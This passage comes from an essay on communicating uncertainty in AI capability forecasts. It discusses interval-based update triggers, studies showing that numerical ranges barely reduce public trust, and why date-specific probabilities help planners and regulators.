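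A compromise is to publish on fixed dates and add an extra update when a new result falls outside a prediction interval chosen in advance. With six new models a year, an 80% interval would trigger about 1.2 extra updates a year even if the trend hadn't changed. A 95% interval would trigger one about every three years. The 95% interval is the better trigger for a public announcement, but a result outside the 80% interval is a reasonable prompt to recheck the data privately.

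### Do ranges make readers stop listening?

Publishers like headlines such as "doubling every seven months" because people repeat a single number more easily than a range. They also fear that a range will make them look ignorant. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings lowered it more.

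In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants used overnight temperature forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they lost less trust in the forecasts when these turned out to be wrong.

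Both results support publishing the uncertainty in numbers, but neither setting closely resembles AI forecasting. Unemployment figures describe the present, and weather forecasters get daily feedback. Someone reading a milestone forecast may have to act years before the outcome, and can use a wide interval to justify what they already wanted to do. Some readers will dismiss an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours as worthless, and others will remember only the upper bound.

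When an interval is wide, the publisher can still say what it rules out. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, but even its lower end was above what METR's original trend implied, so the estimate was strong evidence against that slower trend.

Probabilities for particular dates help more, because people usually have to decide whether to be ready by a certain time. The model behind the example report gives a 13% chance that the horizon reaches 167 hours by the end of 2026, and a 79% chance by the end of 2027. A company planning its hiring for 2026 might reasonably ignore the 13% chance, but a regulator that needs two years to write a rule and would be badly exposed if the milestone came early should not. Neither could get these probabilities from a forecast of "June 2027" or from a 19-month interval alone.
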